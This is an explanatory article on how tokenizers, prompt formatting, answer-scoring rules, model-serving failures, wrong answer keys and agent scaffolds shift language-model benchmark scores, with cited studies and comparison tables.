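Tokenizers also change what a model learns, and arithmetic was an early example. Some tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 34567 becomes 345 and 67. The last token stands for ones in the first number and for tens and ones in the second. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives each position a fixed place value. Meister cites a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse in which changing only how digits were tokenized changed math accuracy by about 20%. Some tokenizers, such as Qwen 3's, avoid the issue by making every digit its own token.

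In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and training data, each with the tokenizer of a different existing model. Average accuracy ranged from 76% to 88% on questions in five languages, plus some math and science. They had chosen questions that most of the models could answer, so this range doesn't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) ran the same 14 models on a wide selection of benchmarks. The best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points when averaged over the five languages, and by up to 46 points on a single benchmark. The gap between two tokenizers picked at random would usually be smaller.

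Varying only the tokenizer is hard, though. Every TokSuite model trained on 100 billion tokens, but that was 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer, which reads single bytes, and 477 gigabytes with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model. Giving every model the same text would have required different numbers of training steps. The models also ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because their vocabularies differed in size. Vocabulary size can't fully explain the ranking, since Lopardo and colleagues found three models with vocabularies of around 250,000 tokens spread across it.

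The tokenizers differed more clearly when the questions contained typos, missing accents or unusual characters. Altıntaş and colleagues found that such changes reduced accuracy by 17% of its original level with one tokenizer, TokenMonster, and by 27% with another, Tekken. TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on the clean questions, so a ranking can depend on how clean the test's text is. Decorative Unicode lettering cut accuracy by 53% on average but by only 11% with the XGLM tokenizer, because it converts such characters to plain ones before they reach the model. The pattern looked similar at larger sizes, with average drops of 26%, 26% and 22% for models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

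Meister controlled the comparison more tightly by holding the vocabulary size at about 128,000 tokens and varying how the tokenizer was built. Tokenizers that used their vocabulary more evenly gave clearly better bits per byte on the languages in the training data (a rank correlation of −0.80), but evenness had no significant correlation with scores on BLiMP or MBPP. Noise may partly explain this, since every gap between models ranked next to each other on MBPP was smaller than the typical variation from retraining one model (6.4 points). In a larger study of 159 models, Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 measures of tokenizer quality and also found none that reliably predicted task scores.

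Language seems to matter more than any of these measures. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) trained models of two sizes on mostly English text with six tokenizers. On English reasoning benchmarks, the larger models' averages all fell between 54.7% and 56.3%, and the small models' ranking didn't reliably predict the large models' ranking. They then trained the models further to translate between English and four other languages. On translation, the ranking was nearly the same at both sizes, and a small model with a multilingual tokenizer made fewer errors than a model almost five times as large with GPT-2's English-centered tokenizer.

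Lotz and colleagues call the effect on English tasks negligible, which may be slightly too strong. One of their large models scored 39.0 on summarizing English news, while the other five scored between 42.1 and 43.0. With one training run per tokenizer, we can't tell whether the tokenizer caused the lower score. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compared released models and likewise found that tokenizer quality predicted scores in other languages but not in English once model size was taken into account. Those models were also trained on different amounts of text in each language, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. All of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the effect on models that large is unknown.

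### Choosing the likeliest answer string

A tokenizer can also affect a score through the scoring rule. Evaluators often score a multiple-choice question by computing the probability of each answer text and counting the most likely one as the model's choice. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so some evaluators divide each log-probability by the text's length in characters or bytes before comparing the answers.

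Neither version is neutral between tokenizations. For Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained model, every token costs the same number of bits, so without length normalization the answer with the fewest tokens wins. With it, the answer with the fewest tokens per character wins. Take two invented tokenizers with 32,768 tokens each, so that every token costs 15 bits, and a question whose correct answer is "carbon dioxide":

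| | "carbon dioxide" (14 characters) | "helium" (6 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer 1 | 2 tokens, 30 bits, 2.1 per character | 1 token, 15 bits, 2.5 per character |
| Tokenizer 2 | 3 tokens, 45 bits, 3.2 per character | 1 token, 15 bits, 2.5 per character |

Without normalization, both models choose "helium". With normalization, the first model gets the question right and the second gets it wrong, though neither encodes any knowledge of chemistry.

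Over a whole benchmark, these accidents largely cancel out. In tests of such untrained models with 81 vocabulary sizes, accuracy on answer texts varied by a few points at most, and no size was consistently ahead. Training should weaken the effect further but doesn't eliminate it. Meister cites a 2025 estimate by Lesci and colleagues that a trained model can give a string up to 17 times as much probability when it is one token as when it is two, a difference of about 4 bits, which is enough to decide a close question.

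Test software usually tokenizes the question and answer together, then scores the tokens that come after the question. With the TokenMonster and BLOOM tokenizers, a single token can contain the end of the question and the start of the answer, so the score may leave out part of the answer or include part of the question.

Scoring option letters avoids most of this, since the letters normally have the same number of tokens. Evaluators can also let the model write its answer and then check it. This removes the bias from the scoring, but the tokenizer then determines how much the model can write within a token limit.

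### Token limits, prices and score curves

Developers sometimes change the tokenizer between versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7 and again with Claude Sonnet 5. For Sonnet 5, the company put the increase in tokens at about 30%. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted the tokens in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in a file of Python code. The last column of the table converts Sonnet 5's output limit of 128,000 tokens into Sonnet 4.6 tokens:

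| Text | Sonnet 4.6 tokens | Sonnet 5 tokens | Ratio | Output limit in Sonnet 4.6 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 | 90,000 |
| Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 | 96,000 |
| Python | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 | 127,000 |

No single conversion factor works for all content. These counts also come from text that people wrote, and the ratio could be different for a model's own reasoning.

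If a new tokenizer uses $r$ times as many tokens for the same text, a model can write only $1/r$ times as much text under a fixed token limit. For example, if a solution in English took 100,000 tokens with the old tokenizer, it would take about 142,000 with the new one, and a limit of 128,000 would cut it off.

The context window, which limits how much text a model can take into account at once, also holds less text. Sonnet 5's window of a million tokens holds as much English as about 705,000 of the old tokens. An agent that keeps a record of its work in the window therefore has to drop or summarize earlier steps sooner. Images can also take up more of the window. Willison found that one large screenshot took three times as many tokens with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6. The tokenizer is probably not the main cause, because Opus 4.7 also accepts images at a higher resolution.

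If the price per token stays the same, the same text costs $r$ times as much. Opus 4.7 has the same per-token prices as Opus 4.6, so Willison expected it to be around 40% more expensive. The cost of a task also depends on how much the model writes. With $r=1.42$, a new version that needs 30% less text for a task costs about the same as the old one, because 1.42 × 0.70 ≈ 0.99.

Evaluators often plot a model's score against the number of tokens it may spend. If the new version gets as much out of each page of text as the old one did, its score with $T$ tokens is

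$$S_{\text{new}}(T)=S_{\text{old}}(T/r)$$

If a new tokenizer produces $r$ times as many tokens for the same text, every point on the curve moves right by the same distance on a chart with a logarithmic token axis. If the score rises by, say, 6 points with each doubling of the budget, the new version appears $6\log_2 r$ points worse at any given number of tokens. That is 2.6 points for a ratio of 1.35, the top of the range Anthropic gave for Opus 4.7, and 3.3 points for the 1.46 that Willison measured. Where the curve is flat, the change doesn't affect the score.

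This calculation may overstate the loss. A model does a round of computation for every token, so splitting the same text into more tokens gives it more computation per word, which might improve its answers. An outsider can't easily separate this effect from the other changes between the two versions.

### Characters, money, time and computation

Evaluators can measure budgets in characters instead of tokens. A text has the same number of characters whichever tokenizer a model uses, so character counts work well for comparing models that write in the same language. They work badly across languages because, as Chiu notes, a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter. Counting words doesn't solve this, since some languages, such as Thai, don't put spaces between words. Outsiders also can't count characters if a company hides a model's reasoning and reports only how many tokens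 it took.

Cost is the natural measure for a buyer, and it accounts for differences in both tokenizers and model size. But price is also a business decision, so a model's cost can change when the model doesn't. Sonnet 5 launched at $2 per million input tokens, with the price due to rise to $3 after 31 August 2026, which would make any earlier chart of its score against cost out of date.

Time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and how busy it is. Lotz and colleagues report training times that show how noisy this measure can be. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4's tokenizer took 2,050 hours of processor time to train, while their 2.7-billion-parameter model with the Falcon tokenizer took 1,670. A size difference of about 4% hardly explains a 23% difference in time, so the machines or the software probably contributed.

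Computation, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, is closest to what researchers usually want to hold equal, and comparing models by it can give a very different picture from comparing them by token count. The TokSuite model that reads single bytes has about 1.3 billion parameters, and the one with XGLM's tokenizer has about 2.3 billion. Roughly half of the extra billion parameters are in a lookup table that requires no arithmetic, so the XGLM version computes with about 1.8 billion parameters per token, or about 40% more than the byte-level model. But its tokens cover 4.8 bytes of text on average, so it needs less than a third of the byte-level model's computation per byte. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which would probably widen the gap. The calculation also requires parameter counts, which companies often keep secret for their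 commercial models.

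## How much do prompt format, answer scoring and test software change a score?

Changing the software that prompts a model and scores its answers can change the score a lot, even if the model and its tokenizer stay the same. This also happens on plain question-and-answer benchmarks, where the model doesn't act as an agent.

### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the test software. Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU, while the leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.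 Stanford's HELM project had a third version of the test code.

All three versions gave the model five solved examples before each question, and their prompts looked almost the same. The Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". The versions differed more in how they determined the model's answer:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
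- HELM took the most likely next token from the whole vocabulary, so a model that preferred some other word got no credit.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three. These are the scores of six of them, in percent:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
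| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by almost 8 points with the original code but trailed it by 4 with the Harness. Scores from the original code and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points for all eight models, so comparing four letters or the whole vocabulary made little difference. The most likely cause of the large gaps is that the Harness scored complete answers, whose probability also depends on their length and wording.

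The Harness lowered some scores but raised those of the weakest models. These models got about 25% when scored on letters, which is what guessing would give, but 33% to 35% when scored on complete answers. They apparently couldn't connect an answer to its letter, though they gave the text of the right answer a somewhat higher probability than the text of the wrong ones. As a result, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models was 38 points with the original code and only 19 with the Harness.

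None of the three methods is simply a mistake. Hugging Face considered preferring the original method because it gave the highest average scores, but noted that restricting the choice to four letters might help weak models too much. Contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

### Prompt format

Prompt changes that a person would barely notice can also change scores. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed performance by up to 76 points on a set of language tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a large 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who found significant differences in accuracy between rewordings of the same prompt. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya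 and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to multiple-choice tests, such as reordering the options, moved models by up to eight places in the rankings.

Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates one solved example from the next in a prompt, such as a comma or a new line. They tried 30 separators. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. They could put any of these models in first place by choosing the separator. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29 points).

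GPT-4o had the most extreme result, scoring 79% on MMLU with "@" as the separator and 33% with "?". But the gap between the best and worst formats exaggerates the variation an evaluator would normally encounter, because it can only grow as researchers try more formats, and one bad format can account for most of it. GPT-4o averaged 69% across the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and "?" alone contributed more than half of the variance. A new line, probably the most common choice in practice, was among the best separators.

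Accuracy alone doesn't reveal why a format fails. The model may get the question wrong, or it may give the right answer in a form that the software can't read. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, recorded both. The study covered four models, seven question-and-answer benchmarks and five prompt templates, which asked for the answer in different forms, such as plain text or JSON, a common format for structured data. Each combination had 200 questions, asked five times each, for a total of 140,000 responses. The index is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst template, and Mehta calculated the same difference for the share of responses that the software could read. Both are in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

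| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 scored poorly with one template mostly because of punctuation. The template asked for JSON and nothing else, but Phi-4 began 85% of its responses with a code fence, a line of punctuation that marks the following text as code. The software could read only 2.8% of its responses to this template and marked 0.7% correct. With the best template for each benchmark, Phi-4 averaged at least 76%. Across all 140 combinations, each additional percentage point of readable responses was associated with about 0.8 points more accuracy, after accounting for the model, the benchmark and the template.

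Mehta's test used an unusually strict limit, cutting every response off after 24 tokens. One template asked the model to reason before answering, which is almost impossible in 24 tokens. Evaluators who allow longer responses should see smaller score ranges. *Format Sensitivity Index* is therefore better evidence about what causes large score swings than about their usual size.

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a 2026 conference paper that reproduced four benchmarks, reports that prompt design shifted accuracy by a more typical 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions on different types of task. No prompt was best for everything, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by choosing the best prompt on one benchmark and using it on the others.

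### Reading and marking the answer

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each, and scored the answers both with each benchmark's usual automatic rule and with a model judge. The judge is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and checks whether the response means the same as the correct answer.

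They ranked the models separately under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, as the average correlation between every pair of templates. A value of 1 means that every template gives the same order:

| Benchmark | Models | Automatic rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
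| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the automatic rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. In one case, replacing the option letters with numbers had completely reversed the ranking of the four models.

On MATH, the judge had almost nothing to correct, because the automatic rule simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal. Much of the prompt sensitivity on the other tests therefore came from poor rules, and a well-written rule can give scores as stable as a judge's.

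For the three multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed both the marking and the way the models answered. Their automatic rule compared the probabilities of the options, as the original MMLU code did, while the judge marked written answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write, and a simple program that finds the chosen letter in the response might have achieved much of it. Results on GPQA Diamond also remained fairly unstable even with the judge. All four models in that row are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and if their true abilities are close, chance can easily change their order on a test of 198 questions. Adding three stronger commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, partly because almost no change of prompt reverses a large gap in ability.

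The judge seems to have been reliable. Hua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the models being tested, and repeated the ARC-Challenge marking with GPT-4o-mini. The two judges' average scores differed by at most 0.8 points for any model, and Gemini scored slightly lower when it was the judge. Both judges' marks also mostly matched those of human markers. But comparing a short answer with a known solution is easy. Judging whether two long formulas are equivalent is harder, and the judge can introduce errors. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote their physics problems for *TheoPhysEval* so that every answer was a number or a sequence of numbers.

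Poor marking rules still affect recent models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They found cases in which a single change to the software moved a score by most of the scale:

| Model and test | Change to the software | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | Stop cutting off the response at the first new line | 0% | 85.9% |
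| GPT-5.4, SecEval | Raise the response limit from 5 tokens to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | Accept responses that begin with the answer, instead of requiring an exact match | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4, CTI-Bench (root causes) | Count unreadable answers as wrong instead of leaving them out | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4, RedSage-Bench | Compare option probabilities instead of reading the written answer | 45.7% | 86.6% |
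| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | Compare option probabilities instead of reading the written answer | 85.9% | 59.2% |

Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the software stopped it at a new line in that reasoning. Fixing this also required a larger token limit and removing the reasoning before marking. GPT-5.4 never received the SecEval questions because Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted it, rejects requests with a limit below 16 tokens. Its 0.3% score came from letters that the software found in the error messages. The software could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. With software that could read the rest, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%.

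The differences in the last two rows are harder to attribute to bugs. Comparing probabilities instead of written answers raised Gemma 4's score by 41 points and lowered Qwen3.6's by 27, so the choice between these two standard methods determines which model scores higher.

These are the worst cases, and the effects were much smaller for most models. Across the affected models, changing the rule for reading an answer shifted scores by a median of 1.3 points, and switching between option probabilities and written answers shifted them by a median of 2.8 points. The median spread between prompting styles was 7 points. A published score picked at random is probably roughly right, but there is a small chance that it is off by 40 points or more. A confidence interval based on the number of questions doesn't cover that kind of error.

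Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through one standardized setup, with a model judge. Nine moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark, and Gemma 4 rose on all eight. On MMLU's computer security questions, the four models that specialize in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. That test has only 100 questions, but when the researchers repeatedly redrew the questions at random, every shift of three places or more went in the same direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. Someone who chose a specialized model for its original rank on that test would have relied on a result that was partly due to the software. The researchers acknowledge that the standardized setup involves debatable choices too, so the new ranking is not necessarily the true one.

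### How much of the sensitivity is in the model?

Better marking doesn't remove all of the sensitivity to prompt wording. Human markers in the study by Hua and colleagues checked 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Random sampling can't explain this, because the software always chose the most likely token. With Gemma 2, which is weak on questions as hard as those in GPQA Diamond, the outcome changed for 48% of that benchmark's questions. Average scores were stable because the questions gained under one template roughly offset the questions lost.

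Asking for a particular format can also make a model reason worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, first letting them reason freely and then requiring them to put each step into fields of a JSON structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% both ways, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with JSON, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%. Every response was readable, so marking can't explain the differences.

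Most of Haiku's loss in the JSON condition came from the token limit, since JSON takes up space and many responses were cut off. The longer instructions were not the main problem, because Haiku scored 81% with equally detailed instructions but no required format. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted with four times as many tokens, so the format itself seems to have interfered with its reasoning. Letting the models reason first and then convert the result to JSON recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

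Fan argues that a format does harm when a task is near the limit of what the model can do. Claude Opus 4.7 fits this idea because it dropped from 96% to 91% on problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The difference is only 7 answers out of 133, which is weak evidence that the strongest models are affected. Haiku's results are a problem for the theory. Haiku was as good as Sonnet at the same problems when it could reason freely, so Fan's measure of ability doesn't predict which of the two would suffer.

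Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. The most direct evidence is Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, where scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, a spread no larger than chance could explain. The test covered only one model and one benchmark, but Epoch AI also notes that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs, even though almost everyone uses a different prompt. Such agreement would be unlikely if wording had a large effect.

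Part of the improvement may come from how evaluators now write prompts. None of the four GPQA Diamond templates that Epoch AI compared includes solved examples, so the choice of separator between examples can't affect the score. Repeating the experiment by Su and colleagues with current reasoning models could show whether the models have become more robust or the prompts have just become simpler.

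On this evidence, scoring and test software cause most, but not all, of the swings of 25 points or more. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even though its answers were readable and it had enough tokens. For a strong model on a familiar benchmark, the part of the swing that comes from the model itself is probably a few points. It can be much larger for small models or when a prompt demands a complicated format. Reasoning models write far more before they answer, so they are more likely to break software that expects a short response, as Qwen3.6 did.

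### Failures in how a model is served

Evaluators usually run a model through an online service. When a model's files are public, several companies may offer it, and some run it better than others. Epoch AI tested five such models on GPQA Diamond through different companies, with four runs each and everything else held constant. Every model's score varied between companies, though by different amounts, and Epoch AI considers the choice of company the largest source of variation at this stage of testing.

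Some services returned empty or incomplete replies even though the model hadn't reached its token limit. Others had a lower limit than they advertised and cut off replies that should have fit. Some requests hit a ten-minute time limit. One service never received the setting for reasoning effort, so an evaluator who used it might wrongly conclude that more reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss.

Many services also limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and return an error when a customer exceeds the limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. It did this on purpose, because the aim was to compare the services. For the scores it publishes about models, it makes sure that almost no such errors remain. An evaluator who doesn't check will publish a score that is too low. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly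 and a share $f$ of the requests fail at random, the score becomes

$$a\times(1-f)$$

With 77% correct answers and 10% failed requests, that is about 69%.

Leaving out the failed requests fixes this only if the failures are random. Rate-limit errors are probably close to random, since they depend on how busy the service is. Replies cut off by the length limit aren't, because a model tends to write more on hard questions. If an evaluator drops those replies, the remaining questions are easier than the full set and the score is too high. The evaluator has to rerun them with a higher limit or, if the limit is a deliberate part of the test, count them as wrong.

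These problems affect new models most. In Epoch AI's tests, services ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Companies usually fix such bugs over time, but independent evaluators want to publish results as soon as a model comes out, so a new open model can look weaker in its first weeks than it is. Comparing it with an older model then partly measures how long the services have had to fix their software.

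Output limits can affect the scores of the strongest commercial models too. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 got no credit for one of the 50 problems because it repeatedly hit its output limit. It solved the same problem in a separate run without web search.

The interface between the test software and the model can also lose information. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, reported that its model M2 scored 87 on Tau², a test of tool use over many steps, with its earlier reasoning available and 64 without it. M2 reasons between steps and relies on its earlier plans and conclusions. OpenAI's Chat Completions, the most widely used interface, had no way to send that reasoning back to the model with the next request. Epoch AI cites the 23-point gap as a difference between two interfaces, but MiniMax compared keeping the reasoning with discarding it, and software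 can discard it even when the interface supports sending it back.

The effect was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, which tests web research, but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark of single questions avoids the problem because there is no earlier reasoning to lose. MiniMax published no error margins and was promoting its own interface, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible. OpenAI reports a smaller gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. Sending every model through the same old interface handicaps only the models that need their earlier reasoning, though the evaluator may believe the comparison is fair.

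### Wrong answer keys

Even if the software reads every answer correctly, the official answer may be wrong. This matters more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answer. A model that is right on 98% of the questions then scores about 88%, and five out of six answers marked wrong are actually right. A model that is right on 90% scores 81%. The gap between the two shrinks only from 8 points to 7, but both look much further from a perfect score than they are.

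Even careful benchmarks can contain more errors than their makers expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI maintains, written and checked by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cautiously assumed errors in 10% of the problems, when the organization knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the benchmark. The earlier estimate of how many problems were out of reach for models therefore no longer holds.

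Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check answers from six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they examined, 194 were faults in the question or the official answer, 95 were faults in the marking, and 19 were mistakes by the model. In one case, the marking software gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the official answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt6P/18$.

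Correcting such faults can change a ranking. On PHYBench, where the marking was the main problem, the scores before and after correction were:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

After the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place to first, but only 87 questions remained, so the three models are effectively tied. The original 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol came far more from how they wrote their formulas than from differences in physics ability.

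However, the physicists' choice of which questions to check affects the result. On four of the six benchmarks, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed in every attempt. Among the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, they found 86 flawed ones this way and removed them, leaving 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. Removing questions that a model almost always misses automatically raises its score. If all of its accepted answers had been on the remaining questions, the removal alone would have raised its score to 82%.

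It is still right to remove broken questions, but nobody checked the ones GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently answered correctly, and some of those may be broken too. This gives it an advantage over the other models, because their failures on any such questions still count. It was level with Claude Fable 5 before the correction and led by 3 points afterwards, a lead that could come entirely from which questions were checked.

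CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of solids and similar materials, provides cleaner evidence because the physicists checked every question, whether or not the model had missed it, and used the same model to judge answers before and after the corrections. They repaired 29 questions and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%, Fable 5's from 54% to 85% and Gemini's from 51% to 78%. The order of the three models stayed the same.

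Checking only suspicious cases saves a lot of work but produces many false alarms. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with web search reviewed 998 of them. It confirmed an error in the answer key for 238 and found the key correct for 653, so the majority answer among models is not a reliable substitute for an expert's judgment.

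When a very strong model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be more likely to be wrong. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web search, at first appeared to have failed several of them. The researchers went back to the physicists, who found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every corrected case. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and Opus 5.5 came second with 46. On a 50-problem test, each wrong key can lower a model's score by 2 percentage points, so three wrong keys that affected only Astra would have erased its lead.

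## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold, machine and budget?

Test software can affect the score on a multiple-choice question at only a few points. But an agent may take a hundred steps on a single task, and at each step the scaffold affects what the model reads and what it can do next. The agent's computer can also run out of memory, and its budget can run out before the task is done.

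### One coding task, step by step

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* presents a benchmark with 731 public programming tasks from real software projects. For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature. It earns credit if its changes make a set of failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

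Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, describes one such task, which is to fix how the program Ansible handles bcrypt, a method of protecting stored passwords. The scaffold writes the first message the model receives, which contains the task, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the instructions and tool descriptions in three scaffolds, which they call harnesses, and found 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

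The model then has to find the right code. Mini-SWE-agent gives it only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. In the Ansible task, a plain text search easily finds the high-level functions that deal with bcrypt, but the fix belongs in a low-level utility. Joobandi reports that most agents stopped at the high-level functions. Auggie, a product of Joobandi's employer, found the utility using an index of the whole codebase.

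A model only produces text, so the scaffold has to recognize a request such as "run this command", carry it out and return the result. If the request is malformed, the scaffold may pass the error back to the model, try again or stop. If a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't.

The history grows with each step, and the scaffold sends it to the model again. Claude Code and OpenCode summarize the earlier steps when the history nears the context window's limit. Mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, so a long run ends when the window is full. The scaffold also stops the run after a set number of steps. Scale Labs' leaderboard mixes results with limits of 50 and 250 steps, and some of its scores come from mini-SWE-agent instead of its usual scaffold, SWE-Agent.

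A scaffold can also do nearly all of a task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a data-collection test where this happened and different models got identical scores. When the models had to handle retries, duplicates and submission themselves, and the results were checked against the true data, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

### Reports of large effects

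*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model. In one of its main examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SWE-Agent and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in the standard scaffold.

But the 55.4% figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues took it from a leaderboard run by Morph, which makes a search tool for coding agents, and Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. Joobandi ran the same model in Claude Code on the same 731 tasks and got 49.8%. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports 51.4% using Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line. That is close to the 51.6% that Anthropic had published.

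| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Self-reported, listed by Quesma |

The two Claude Code scores are further apart than Joobandi's Claude Code score and Scale Labs' SWE-Agent score. The tests may have used different versions and settings, and the agents may have had different access to the published fixes, which CAIS had to block. The true effect of moving Opus 4.5 from SWE-Agent to Claude Code is probably closer to 4 points than to 10.

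The comparison with the spread in scores between models also depends on which models one includes. Scores on Scale Labs' full leaderboard run from 1.5% to 61.5%. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability, and that choice itself keeps the differences between models small.

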